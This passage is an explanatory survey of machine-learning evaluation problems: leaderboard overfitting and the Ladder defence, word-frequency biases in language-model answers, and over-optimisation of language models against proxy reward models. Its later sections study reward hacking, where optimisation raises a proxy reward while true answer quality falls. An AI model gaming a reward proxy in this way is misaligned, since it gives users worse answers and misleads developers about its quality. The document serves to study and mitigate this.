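For any given test, μ and σ are the same for every classifier, so the one with more skill always scores higher. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, classifiers with skills 1 and 2 score 76 and 92 per cent. Raising the average difficulty μ to 1 lowers their scores to 50 and 76 per cent. This is presented as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that a single number captures each model's skill, which fails if one model relies on a cue that another ignores.

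### Why reuse did so little damage

Adaptive overfitting is easy to produce on purpose. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on a contest with yes-or-no questions. Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 hidden answers, and an attacker submits 1,000 lists of random guesses. About half of the lists score slightly above 50 per cent by luck. The attacker keeps these and, for each question, takes the answer that most of them give. Each list has only a tiny advantage, but the majority vote combines them. The resulting list would match about 61 per cent of the leaderboard's answers, but only about 50 per cent of the answers to other questions.

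With their remedy, the Ladder, the leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. The attacker can no longer tell which of the unsuccessful lists were slightly better than chance. Among 1,000 random lists, only seven or eight would set a new record even without a margin.

This restriction also gives a mathematical guarantee. With a margin of η, a score between 0 and 1 can improve only about 1/η times, so the leaderboard reveals little information however many entries it receives. For k submissions and n hidden answers, Blum and Hardt prove that the leaderboard's error is, with high probability, at most of the order of

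(ln(kn) / n)^(1/3)

On an ordinary leaderboard the attack produces an error that grows like √(k/n). With 4,000 hidden answers, going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies that error by ten but raises the Ladder's bound by only about 13 per cent. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) gives a randomised version whose error shrinks faster as the test grows. The guarantee is weaker if entrants can open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of hidden answers needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

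Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest using the Ladder, and it produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own system. The contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does little harm, but it doesn't show that the contest needed it.

Researchers may unintentionally follow something like the Ladder if they use a test only to check whether a new method clearly beats the best one so far. Recht and colleagues mention another possible explanation, that the models people try are too similar for any to exploit a test's quirks. Their data did not favour either explanation.

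### Rankings and scores

In his book, Hardt calls model rankings, rather than scores, the "primary scientific product" of benchmarks. Besides rebuilt tests, his evidence includes ImageNot, which he describes in an essay on the book. Researchers designed this dataset of noisy web images to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

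The language tests support this less clearly. Gururangan and colleagues' three leading models kept their order on the hard pairs, but on HANS the order changed. On MultiNLI, ESIM came second to BERT with 77 per cent, and SPINN, which also receives a grammatical analysis of each sentence, came last of four with 67. On the HANS examples where the heuristics give the wrong answer, SPINN averaged about 6 per cent and ESIM about 1. Four models with scores this low are weak evidence, but the change in order fits the difficulty model's weak point, since these models differed in which cues they could use as well as in overall skill. Rebuilding a test by the original procedure would not expose such a difference, because new workers given SNLI's old instructions would probably reproduce cues such as "outdoors".

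Hardt qualifies his conclusion for today's language models. Developers train them on different and often undisclosed text, so a weaker model may rank higher because its training data were closer to the test. He proposes fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. Benchmarks also now combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark of this kind can change the order at the top. Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", a phrase that also appears in Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The interview presents him as believing that today's benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

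## 2020–2026: answers that follow how common the words are

The cues in SNLI and MultiNLI came from the habits of the people who wrote those datasets. A model pretrained on web text can pick up a more general cue, which is how common a word, number or phrase is. It may then answer correctly more often when the right answer is common, even in tasks like arithmetic, where frequency should make no difference.

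### Why prediction favours common words

Suppose a model can work out from the context only that the next word is either "30" or "29", and that "30" follows in 80 per cent of such cases in its training text. If it gives each word a probability of one half, its average loss is 0.69. If it gives "30" a probability of 0.8, the average loss falls to

−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

No other split of probability scores better, so training moves an unsure model towards the frequencies in its text. This is correct as a forecast, but a user wants a single answer. A program that always picks the model's most likely word will return "30" every time, including the 20 per cent of cases where "29" is right.

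McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use Bayes' rule to extend this argument to tasks with only one right answer:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The last factor is how likely the output is as text, whatever the question. If only one output can go with the input, the first factor should be zero for all the others, and the last factor should not matter. But a neural network rarely gives anything a probability of exactly zero. If the input fits the right answer 20 times as well as a wrong one, but the wrong one is 100 times as likely as text, the wrong answer comes out five times as likely overall. McCoy and colleagues claim only that systems trained to predict text should behave in a similar way, not that they carry out this calculation. In one of their examples, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, correctly counted 30 letters but also answered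 30 when there were 29.

### Common and rare numbers

To measure such an effect directly, researchers need to know what text a model was trained on. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, used models whose training text is public. They counted how often each number appeared in it, then gave the models arithmetic questions, usually after a few solved examples. Their measure was the performance gap:

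gap = accuracy on the most frequent tenth of terms − accuracy on the least frequent tenth

The largest model, GPT-J-6B, multiplied numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50. Given two solved examples, it got 35.9 per cent right on average, with a gap of 77.6 points between common and rare numbers. It scored more than 20 points higher on questions that began with 24 than on those that began with 23. On addition, it got 88.2 per cent right, with a gap of 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers had appeared in the training text on the order of millions of times.

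Extra examples helped mostly with the common numbers. In a harder version, the symbol "#" replaced the word "times", and the model had to infer the operation from the examples. Going from 2 examples to 16 raised accuracy from 3.1 to 11.0 per cent but widened the gap between common and rare numbers from 14.1 to 39.6 points. The exception was converting decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end of the number. With eight examples the model got 99.6 per cent of these right and the gap disappeared, as one would expect if it had learned the rule.

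Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim, because something else could explain part of the correlation. Round numbers such as 10 and 20 are both common in text and easy to multiply. GPT-J was also poor at arithmetic, so a gap of this size is weak evidence about later models.

### A cipher with one right answer

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In rot-13, the shift is 13 places. Decoding "Fgnl urer!" means counting back 13 places from each letter, continuing from Z after reaching A, so F becomes S and the full message is "Stay here!" The procedure works equally well for a sensible message and for nonsense.

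GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one. The likely sentences came from a news site. The researchers made the unlikely ones by replacing some words with improbable words of the same length and then shuffling the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

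GPT-4's accuracy also depended on how common the task was. People use rot-13 online to hide spoilers, and it is over 100 times as common in web text as rot-12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, but given the same sentence in rot-12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong result with 7/5 and 31.

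GPT-4 processes tokens rather than letters, but it spelled 99.9 per cent of 1,000 test words correctly. Poor spelling therefore doesn't explain these errors. The prompts didn't ask the model to work step by step, so the experiment shows which cases were harder for GPT-4 but doesn't measure the best it could do.

### What reasoning at length changed

Working step by step made GPT-4 better at decoding ciphers, but its accuracy still depended on how common the answer was. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) gave GPT-4 single words encoded by shifting each letter between 1 and 25 places along the alphabet. All the answers had seven letters and two tokens, and ranged from ordinary words such as "mariner" to strings such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4 scored zero at most shifts when it answered directly. Decoding one letter at a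 time raised its average to 32 per cent, with accuracy varying from 26 to 70 per cent depending on how probable the answer was.

GPT-4 was nearly perfect when the same task used numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic. The number version doesn't require knowing the alphabet, which may explain some of the difference but can't explain why the model decoded likely words better than unlikely ones.

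Accuracy generally fell as the shift grew, as it would if each extra step added a chance of error. It rose again for shifts of 20 to 25, because going back 25 places is the same as going forward one. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which takes the most steps whichever direction is shorter, and this points to memorisation of that popular cipher. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that the model was reasoning, but noisily and with a bias towards familiar tasks and likely answers.

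In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model it had trained by RL to reason at length before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested it on some of the earlier tasks. On the shift cipher it scored 92 per cent for the most likely answers and 47 per cent for the least likely. Both scores were far higher than GPT-4's, but the gap between them was still large.

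o1 improved most clearly on rare versions of common tasks. Earlier models were much better at making acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters, while o1 scored 100 and 99.9 per cent respectively. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse order. It was also better at rot-13 than at rot-12 when the answers were unlikely.

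OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens, which gave a measure of difficulty besides accuracy. In all four tasks that varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens to form acronyms from the second letters of words than from the first letters, although its accuracy was almost the same.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could still influence such a model in two ways. The model may favour likely text as it writes out its reasoning, or lines of reasoning that end in a plausible-looking answer. These results are for a 2024 preview, so they don't establish how large the effect is in the much stronger reasoning models of 2026.

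### Frequency comes first in training

If word frequency is useful to a model when its predictions are uncertain, it should matter most early in training, when almost all of them are. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tested this on 1,418 versions of models saved at different points in training. The models had 14 million to 12 billion parameters and used three different network designs. The study compared the probabilities the models gave to words in new sentences with simple counts from the training text.

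The predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then those of word pairs, and later those of sequences of up to five words. At the peak of the first phase, a word's frequency, its probability after the preceding four words, and its similarity in meaning to the context together explained between 86 and 98 per cent of the variance in the predictions. That share later fell, but it stayed at half or more even in the largest models.

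Even an ideal predictor's probabilities would correlate with word frequency, because common words come next more often, so these figures don't show that a model is only counting words. The better evidence of a bias is that, late in training, models still gave common words higher probabilities than the five-word sequences justified.

Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, looked for the same progression in a task with right and wrong answers. They asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about 15 times the area, but the training text mentioned France 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times. Larger countries do tend to get more mentions, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales, so a model could use frequency as a rough guide to size.

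The researchers trained small models, with 163 million parameters, on natural text plus a small share of solved comparisons of country size. At each stage they tested whether the model's choices were best predicted by which country's name was more frequent, which came first in the question, or which country was really larger. With 0.1 per cent of solved comparisons, the models chose first by frequency, then by position, and finally by actual size. With 0.01 per cent or none, they never learned the task and kept choosing by position. With 1 per cent, they went straight from frequency to actual size.

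To test whether the skewed distribution of names caused the initial frequency phase, Chan and colleagues selected text in which all countries appeared about equally often. The phase became much weaker, and the models learned the task sooner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although the selection also changed the text's subject matter.

Larger models trained on ordinary text showed a similar order. In the open OLMo-2 family, the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to compare areas. The 13-billion model began to after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion model after about 400 billion. The researchers also gave the largest model nine kinds of comparison, each in a "larger" and a "smaller" version. At the earliest saved stage of training, name frequency best predicted the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. These included eight of the nine "smaller"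 versions, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was not simply showing partial knowledge of the facts.

Late in training, after the small models had learned the task, they were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

### People do this too

One objection is that word frequency affects people too. Psychologists have found that people make fewer errors when the right form of a word is common, and more when a wrong alternative is common. Psychologists generally don't conclude from this that people don't know grammar, so a frequency effect alone can't show that a model has failed to learn a rule.

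Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, found that BERT appeared to follow a rule for matching verbs to subjects, but that word frequency also affected its answers. They trained the model themselves, so they knew which words it had seen together. They then tested whether it chose the correct singular or plural verb in grammatical but meaningless sentences. A model that had only memorised pairs of subjects and verbs would get half of the pairs it had not seen wrong. BERT got 17.6 per cent of them wrong, compared with 15.6 per cent of the pairs it had seen, which suggests it had learned something close to the general rule.

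BERT's errors still depended heavily on frequency. The error rate was 2.2 per cent when the right verb form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5 per cent when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common. The word "combat", for example, appeared 102 times as often as "combats". Wei and colleagues then changed how often verb forms appeared in the training data, and confirmed that frequency was a cause of the errors. BERT made errors with rare verbs largely because it had not learned which form was singular, but that didn't explain why a much more common form could override the rule.

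The objection is therefore right that frequency effects don't rule out a learned rule. But if the model often produces the more common form when someone needs the rarer one, the rule is of limited use to that person. A test made mostly of common words will also overstate how well the model handles rare ones, whether or not people have the same weakness.

The size of this overstatement depends on the skill. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) rebuilt a standard grammar test with common, rare and very rare words. It covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each kind at each level of rarity. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. On average, very rare words lowered accuracy by only 0.6 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They lowered the probability of both sentences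 in a pair but rarely changed which was more probable.

Drops were larger than average where the answer depends on knowledge of a particular word. For example, choosing "Splicers weren't readjusted" over "Splicers weren't flounced" requires knowing that one can readjust something but not flounce it. When the researchers prompted models to judge whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy fell by 15.1 points on one type of passive sentence and by 17.9 on one test of reflexive pronouns. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement, which shows in a word's ending, held up well and sometimes improved. Common words can make agreement harder to judge, since "bags" in "The man bags" could be a noun or a verb.

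Three native speakers judged 720 of the pairs. On constructions where the models did worse with rarer words, the speakers' accuracy, excluding pairs they could not decide, fell from 97.7 per cent with common words to 87.7 per cent with very rare ones. They were also undecided twice as often with the very rare words, so some items were obscure or ambiguous. When White and Arase kept only the pairs on which at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence, the models' average drop on these constructions shrank from 6.7 to 4.2 points. Human judgements therefore help to separate a model's weakness from a fault in the questions.

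### Choosing training text to suit a test

Word frequency can also affect which training data look best. Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026), in *Lexical Popularity*, set out to quantify how pretraining affects performance. In finished models it is hard to separate the influence of the text from that of the model's size and training method. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, therefore trained models from scratch on four collections of web text, using the same method for each. They measured how closely the word frequencies in each collection matched those in a benchmark:

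mismatch = −Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w)

Here Q(w) is the word w's share of all the words in the benchmark, and P(w) is its share of the training text. If every benchmark word were twice as common in the training text, the mismatch would fall by one bit. On all ten benchmarks, the collections with less mismatch generally produced higher-scoring models. Nearly all the benchmark words appeared in all four collections, so the important difference was how often they appeared.

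Collections differ in more than their vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues next used documents from a single collection. They ranked the documents by how much each improved the match with seven benchmarks, kept between 20 and 100 per cent of them, and trained a model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. The average score on the seven benchmarks rose each time the selection became stricter, by about 14 points per bit. The average on four other benchmarks showed no such trend, even though they shared about as much vocabulary with the seven as the seven did with one another.

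This is Goodhart's law in data selection. A developer who saw only the seven target scores would think the stricter selection had produced a better model in general. Some of the gain may still reflect real knowledge, because documents that share a test's vocabulary often share its subject.

### Controlled tests and remedies

A test for frequency effects has to vary how common the items are while keeping their difficulty the same. If the rare items are also longer or more ambiguous, a lower score on them could have several causes.

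| Test | What varies | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 messages, McCoy and colleagues | How likely the decoded sentence is | The cipher and the length of the replaced words |
| Encoded words, Prabhakar and colleagues | How likely the decoded word is | Seven letters and two tokens |
| Grammar pairs, White and Arase | How common the nouns, verbs and adjectives are | The grammatical contrast |
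| Comparisons, Chan and colleagues | Which name is more frequent | Every pair appears in both orders |

Even when sentences are carefully matched, those made from very rare words also sound odd, because such words seldom occur together. White and Arase searched for their sentences' word pairs in a large collection of American English. For very rare words, 86.3 per cent of the pairs never occurred there, compared with 17.7 per cent for common words. But among sentences of the same kind and rarity, those with the most familiar pairs scored only 2.2 points higher than those with the least familiar, so odd pairs can't account for the largest drops.

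Once a test has such levels, developers can report accuracy for each one. In an invented example, model A gets 90 per cent of common items right and 40 per cent of rare ones, while model B gets 82 and 78 per cent. If nine tenths of the test items are common, A scores 85.0 per cent overall and B scores 81.6. If half are common, A scores 65 per cent and B scores 80. A single average would hide the fact that the ranking depends on the mix of items. Outsiders often can't count the words in a model's training data, but they can use general frequency estimates as a workable substitute. In FreqBLiMP, every base model gave lower probabilities to sentences whose words were rarer by such an estimate.

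Other remedies change how the model is trained or how it works through a problem. Reasoning at length raised accuracy on unlikely answers but used more tokens. McCoy and colleagues also suggest letting a model run Python code, since a program that shifts letters works as well on "xcbrouw" as on "mariner", provided the model writes it correctly. Chan and colleagues propose evening out how often names appear in the training text. They have tried this only in small models.

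Razeghi and colleagues think a small performance gap is necessary but not sufficient for claiming that a model reasons. A model that gets every question wrong also has no gap.

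## 2022–2026: how far a proxy can be optimised before the true goal suffers

When developers optimise a language model against a reward model, its answers usually improve at first. If the developers continue, the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. Finding the turning point requires measuring true quality many times during optimisation. Human ratings are too expensive for that, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model in place of the human raters.

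### A reward model in place of people

The researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT work, called it the gold model, and treated its scores as the truth. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the gold model marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with the gold model throughout.

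They optimised the proxy score with either RL or best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and a program returns the one with the highest proxy score.

They measured the amount of optimisation by KL divergence, which compares the new probability of each output x with its old one:

KL = Σ new(x) · log(new(x) / old(x))

Divergence is measured here in nats, which use the natural logarithm. If a model starts drawing all its answers from what used to be one tenth of its output, without changing their relative probabilities, the divergence is log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

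For best-of-n, a short calculation gives the divergence without running the model. Let u be the share of possible answers that score lower than a given answer. An ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. For the best of n answers the density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, because any of the n could be the winner and the other n − 1 must score lower. The divergence is the average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the winners. Their average log u is −1/n, so

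KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99 = 3.6 nats, and for n = 1,000 it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.9 nats, so writing ten times as many answers adds only about 2.3 nats.

### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the average gold score, with the starting model at zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted their results:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

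RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The numbers α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α reflects how much of the early gain in proxy score carries over to the true goal, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's faults outweigh that gain.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero about 2.7 times as far out. The RL formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope grows without limit.

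With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n gives these results:

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true score peaks at n = 147. A developer would have to generate about 24 million answers to each prompt to lose the whole gain, so the compute required keeps users of best-of-n from reaching the worst declines. RL has no such limit, because each training step starts from the model that the previous step produced.

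Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well.

Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. In RL, α stayed about the same for all proxy sizes while β fell. The value of d at the peak grows exponentially with α/β, so a small fall in β can move the peak a long way. If α/β rises from 2 to 3, the peak moves from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4. More data also helped once a proxy had more than about 2,000 comparisons; with fewer, it did little better than chance. Four times as many comparisons improved the results, but training four times on the same comparisons did not.

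Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. The 6-billion-parameter model started from a higher level and gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

However, KL divergence can't be used to compare methods, because RL needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same change in gold score. The gold model is also only a proxy for what people want, and the experiment leaves out that source of error. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, also deteriorates similarly at high divergence.

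### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. Suppose that the quality of possible answers varies normally with standard deviation σ. The best of N independent answers is then, on average, about σ√(2 log N) better than a typical one. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so in effect the developer is choosing among 2M answers at most. If K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt, they prove that

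gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Either the allowed divergence, K, or the amount of comparison data can limit the gain. With plenty of data, the gain grows with the square root of the divergence, as in the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves, but with little data, raising K does not increase it. K should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, by about 2.3 nats for every tenfold increase.

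Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each proxy could reach rose in line with √(log M), which explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted almost equally well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for this exact formula. The theory also explains only the levelling-off. Real reward models make worse mistakes than it allows for, because it assumes that the proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, in which case further optimisation is wasted but does no harm.

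### Proxies that nobody can exploit

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a proxy can omit part of the true goal and still be safe to optimise. It calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because raising it means gaining at least 1 from those two rooms, while the most that can be lost in the kitchen is 1.

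This safety disappears if the robot may act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability one half, and doing nothing otherwise, scores 0.5 on the proxy and has a true value of 0.5. Cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 but has a true value of 1, so the proxy now ranks the worse behaviour higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If every random mixture of actions is possible, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The result is relevant to language models because they sample their words at random.

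Calling a proxy hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition, which they call "arguably too strict", applies even if training would never find the behaviour that exposes the fault. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition from Laidlaw and colleagues. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward at the start, and counts the proxy as hackable only if optimising it fully leaves the agent doing worse on the true reward than before. By that standard, a model just past the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve is still better than the one they started with.

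### Why the goal rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains the shape of the curve geometrically. The paper represents each way of behaving as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat faces, and any reward corresponds to a direction through it.

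In a simplified, invented example, a writer has 6 hours. Each point of polish takes one hour and each point of accuracy takes two. The proxy is polish plus accuracy, but the reader wants only accuracy. Starting from zero, steepest ascent on the proxy increases both equally until the writer has 2 points of each and no hours left. The proxy is then 4 and the goal is 2. After that, the writer can raise the proxy only by giving up accuracy for polish, gaining two points of polish for each point of accuracy lost. Optimisation ends with 6 points of polish and no accuracy. The proxy stayed the same throughout, and optimising it began to reduce accuracy only because the hours ran out.

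The same example can be used to decide when to stop optimising. The proxy at first rises by 1.41 for each unit of distance travelled, but by only 0.45 after the hours run out. Karwowski and colleagues prove that if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, the true reward cannot fall as long as the proxy's gain per unit of distance stays above sin θ times the gain in the proxy's own direction. Here the angle is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, and a writer following the rule stops at 2 points of each. A developer who wrongly believed the angle was at most 10 degrees would use a threshold of 0.25 and continue to the end, because 0.45 is still above it.

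The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and mazes of random connections. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 experiments. With the rule and a correct θ, it never fell. But the rule stops optimisation as soon as any reward within angle θ of the proxy might fall, so it often missed gains in the true reward. The average loss was between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment.

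### Rare, very large errors

Geometry describes the route that training takes, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang look only at the proxy's errors. They use the equation M = G + ξ from the regressional case, with goal G, measure M and error ξ. They keep the top few per cent of candidates by M and study what happens to G as that share shrinks. The effect on G depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

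Suppose quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and an answer gets a proxy score of 10. The answer could have quality 5 and error 5, or quality 0 and error 10.

If errors follow the same normal distribution, which has a light tail, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely as the pure error. As in the regressional case, the expected quality is half the score, so answers with higher scores are still better on average.

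If the probability of a large error x falls only as 1/x⁴, the error has a heavy tail. An error ten times as large is then 10,000 times less likely, whereas under a normal distribution it would be practically impossible. A score of 10 is now about 17,000 times as likely to come entirely from error as from an even split between quality and error. The expected quality is about 0.4 at a score of 10 and about 0.04 at a score of 100. Beyond a certain point, expected quality falls as the score rises, because an extreme score most likely comes from an extreme error.

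El-Mhamdi and Hoang speak of a weak Goodhart's law when further optimisation is useless, and a strong one when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefine the terms by where the goal ends up, and add a harmless variety:

| Outcome | The goal as selection becomes stricter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches its maximum, and the proxy stays informative | The goal has a heavier tail than the error |
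| Benign | Reaches its maximum, but its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates fades | Normal goal, normal error |
| Weak | Stays below its maximum | Normal goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | The largest errors occur where the goal is lowest |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for how selective a developer can safely be. If the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, the developer should select no fewer than the top 49 per cent of candidates, and if it is 0.99, no fewer than the top 14 per cent. Safely selecting only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures apply when the goal has an upper limit and the error has a heavy tail. In another of their examples, both have heavy tails, with the error's heavier, and harm appears only when selecting about one candidate in four million. A developer therefore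 can't determine when to stop optimising from the correlation alone.

### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption. If goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c, the expected goal among candidates scoring above a high threshold m is about

m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

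With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the multiplier is 0.80 when the two are independent, 0.73 when c = 0.2, and 0.94 when c = −0.2. The multiplier is negative only if the proxy was negatively correlated with the goal from the start, and nobody would choose such a proxy. In this case, dependence therefore changes the size of the gain but not its direction.

Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case with heavy-tailed errors in which large errors mostly occur where the goal is small, and show that optimisation drives the goal to zero. This happens faster with a lighter tail, because a very large error is then an even stronger sign that the goal is small. If the probability of an error x falls as 1/x³, doubling the threshold divides the expected goal by 4, but if it falls as 1/x⁵, doubling the threshold divides it by 16. When the error and the goal are related, the thickness of the tail is therefore not enough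 to predict how optimisation affects the goal.

This may explain a conflict between theory and experiment. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that optimisation under a weakening KL penalty raises quality without limit if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They then examined two open reward models. Rewards for 16,000 answers from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal, and a search for word sequences with extreme rewards found nothing large enough to matter. These results suggest light tails, which ought to prevent over-optimisation, but Gao and colleagues observed it.

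Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in real reward models depend on the quality of the answer. In one of their examples, the proxy has no error on very good and very bad answers but has normally distributed errors on middling ones, whose quality lies between −1 and 1. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Even so, nearly all the highest-scoring answers are middling ones with large positive errors, so their quality is at most 1. Other explanations are possible, including heavy tails that both sampling and the search missed.

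### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual safeguard in RL is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it had the same effect as stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

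The divergence penalty can fail completely when rewards are heavy-tailed. For example, a model might give an answer with a reward of 1,000 or more once in a thousand times and otherwise behave as before. This raises its average reward by at least 1. If such answers originally had a probability of 1,000⁻³, the change adds only about 0.013 nats of divergence, and this shrinks towards zero with larger and rarer rewards. Under a light tail, where the probability of a reward x falls as e⁻ˣ, the same change adds about 1 nat, and choosing more extreme answers doesn't reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that under heavy tails, a model can reach any average reward with almost no divergence while its answers are no better than before. Their proof shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can mislead training where the true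 stakes are also heavy-tailed, as in share trading.

Developers who use early stopping need a way to tell when to stop. Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires the angle θ, and Aouad and colleagues' budget requires a fitted constant. Developers can also check the model against fresh human ratings, or use these ratings to train a new reward model and start again from there. Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that dividing a run of RL into k such rounds would add βd · log k to the final score, if α and β stay the same in each round, but they did not test this. Four rounds would add 1.39βd.

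### Several reward models at once

If reward models make different errors, an answer that exploits one of them should score badly with the others. Suppose three models give one answer scores of 9, 2 and 2, and another answer 4, 4 and 4. The first answer has the higher average, 4.3, but the second wins if the program uses the lowest score or subtracts a penalty for disagreement between the models.

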